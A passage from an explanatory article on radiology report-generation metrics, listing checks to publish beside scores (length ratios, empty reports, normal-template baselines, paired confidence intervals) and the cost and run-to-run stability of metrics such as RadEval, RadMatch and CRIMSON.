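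Schwartz and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the X-ray and picks whichever report asserts more findings. It picked the radiologist's report over LLaVA-Rad's in 62.2% of studies, compared with 64.1% for RadRef. Against MAIRA-2 the gap was wider, with 56.8% for the rule and 66.5% for RadRef, so the image adds something there. RadRef also ignores the side and severity of a finding, so it treats a left effusion the same as a right one.

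### Checks to publish beside the scores

Every metric above has at least one problem with length or empty sections, so the checks below are useful whichever metric a team chooses, and most take seconds.

| Check | Error it exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Length ratio, overall and per report | A change in score that comes from longer or shorter text | A word count |
| Number of empty reports and sections | Failures that a pooled score hides | A count |
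| Rule for empty text | Averages raised or lowered by pairs of blanks | One sentence |
| Section scored and number of studies | Comparisons between different tasks or patients | One sentence |
| Score of a fixed normal report | A score that a system could reach without the image | One more scoring run |
| Share of unique reports | Stock text repeated for many patients | A count |
| Normal and abnormal studies apart | An average that rests on healthy patients | One run of a disease labeller |
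| Ranking of reports on the same study | A metric that only separates easy patients from hard ones | Nothing new if radiologists' counts exist |
| Paired confidence intervals | A lead that depends on which studies are in the test set | Minutes of computing |

The overall length ratio isn't enough on its own, because reports that are too long offset reports that are too short. The median ratio and the range covering the middle half of the reports would show the spread. For ROUGE-L and METEOR, publishing precision and recall separately gives much of the same information.

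RadEval can return a score for each report as well as an average, which makes it easy to list the reports that scored 0. Reports that contain text can also score 0, especially on BLEU-4, so a team has to count empty strings directly. It should do this before any step that deletes failed studies.

The number of studies is as informative as the section name. Xu and colleagues list 74 findings sections and 234 impressions in the CheXpert Plus validation set. Corbière and colleagues could use only 62 of the 200 CheXpert Plus studies on the ReXrank leaderboard because the others have no findings section. This supports the earlier explanation of ReXrank's near-zero BERTScores on combined reports.

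The choice of normal report to use as a template affects the result, so a team should choose it from the training data before seeing the test scores. Corbière and colleagues took the most frequent findings section among normal training reports. On MIMIC-CXR, that text occurred 1,136 times in 62,101 normal reports. They removed its last sentence after a first scoring, but estimated that this could have changed the result by at most 0.05 errors per report. They recommend publishing the template's error count for every test set as a measure of difficulty. That count ranges from 0.38 errors per report on IU X-ray to 5.34 on Merlin-CT, a collection of abdominal CT scans.

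Counting unique reports can miss a system that writes a different text for every patient but ignores the image. Merlin, a CT model, stated that the uterus had been removed in 84% of the Merlin-CT studies, and in 86% of those whose reference describes a prostate. To catch this, one can compare how often a system reports a disease in patients with and without it. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) in 57% of the chest CT studies whose reference mentions it and in 49% of the others. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. An automatic labeller can supply both percentages, so this check takes little more work than counting unique reports.

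Averaging scores separately for normal and abnormal studies would expose a system that writes empty or template-like reports, since it would do well on one group and badly on the other. But if about 6% of the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR test studies are normal, that group has only about 140 studies, so small differences in its average will mean little.

**Same-study ranking** tests the metric itself, so one research team can run it for everyone who uses that metric. ReXVal and RadEval's expert set already include radiologists' error counts. When Corbière and colleagues compared only reports on the same study in the expert set, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON in tau was 0.10, down from 0.27 with all reports pooled.

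Results of this kind also need to be reported with the share of pairs that the metric could order. RadRef's 73.1% on ReXVal, for example, covers only the 61.8% of pairs that it did not score as ties. Counting each tie as half right lowers the figure to 64.3%. A new reading study takes far more work than any other check in the table. Schwartz and colleagues needed two radiologists to read 200 reports each.

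To compute a **paired confidence interval**, researchers usually draw studies at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the test set, then measure the difference between two systems on that sample. Schwartz and colleagues and Corbière and colleagues both repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences. The interval is paired because both systems are scored on the same studies in each draw. On IU X-ray, MAIRA-2 averaged 0.369 significant errors per report and the normal template averaged 0.381. The difference of 0.012 has an interval from −0.031 to 0.053, so MAIRA-2's apparent win could easily be chance.

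RadEval offers a related test that randomly swaps the two systems' reports, study by study, and checks how often the gap is as large as the real one. Either method can overstate certainty when patients have several studies. As a check, Schwartz and colleagues sampled patients instead of studies. The intervals were 0.91 to 1.14 times as wide, and none of their conclusions changed.

A confidence interval doesn't protect against length effects. If one system writes longer reports for every patient, it will do so in every random draw, and its METEOR gain will look firmly established.

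### What the metrics cost to run

RadEval offers 16 metrics through one interface, including BLEU, ROUGE, RadGraph-F1, RadCliQ, GREEN and CRIMSON, but not METEOR or RadMatch. Based on the per-report times in its documentation, scoring the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR test studies would take about 0.2 seconds with BLEU, 6 minutes with RadCliQ and an hour and a half with GREEN. RadMatch takes 7 to 13 seconds per chest X-ray report on two consumer graphics cards, or 5 to 8 hours for the same test set. Running 32 reports at once cut this to 0.58 seconds per report on ReXVal, whose texts are short.

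Language-model metrics can also give the same report different scores on different runs. Corbière and colleagues scored the ReXVal reports five times with CRIMSON, and only 62% of the reports got the same score every time. With RadMatch, 99.5% did over four runs. But RadMatch's error count depends on the language model it uses. Strong models that agree about equally well with the radiologists found between 1.40 and 1.62 errors per report in the same ReXVal texts. Papers that use such a metric therefore need to name the language model and its version, or a later team could mistake a change in the scoring model for a better report generator.
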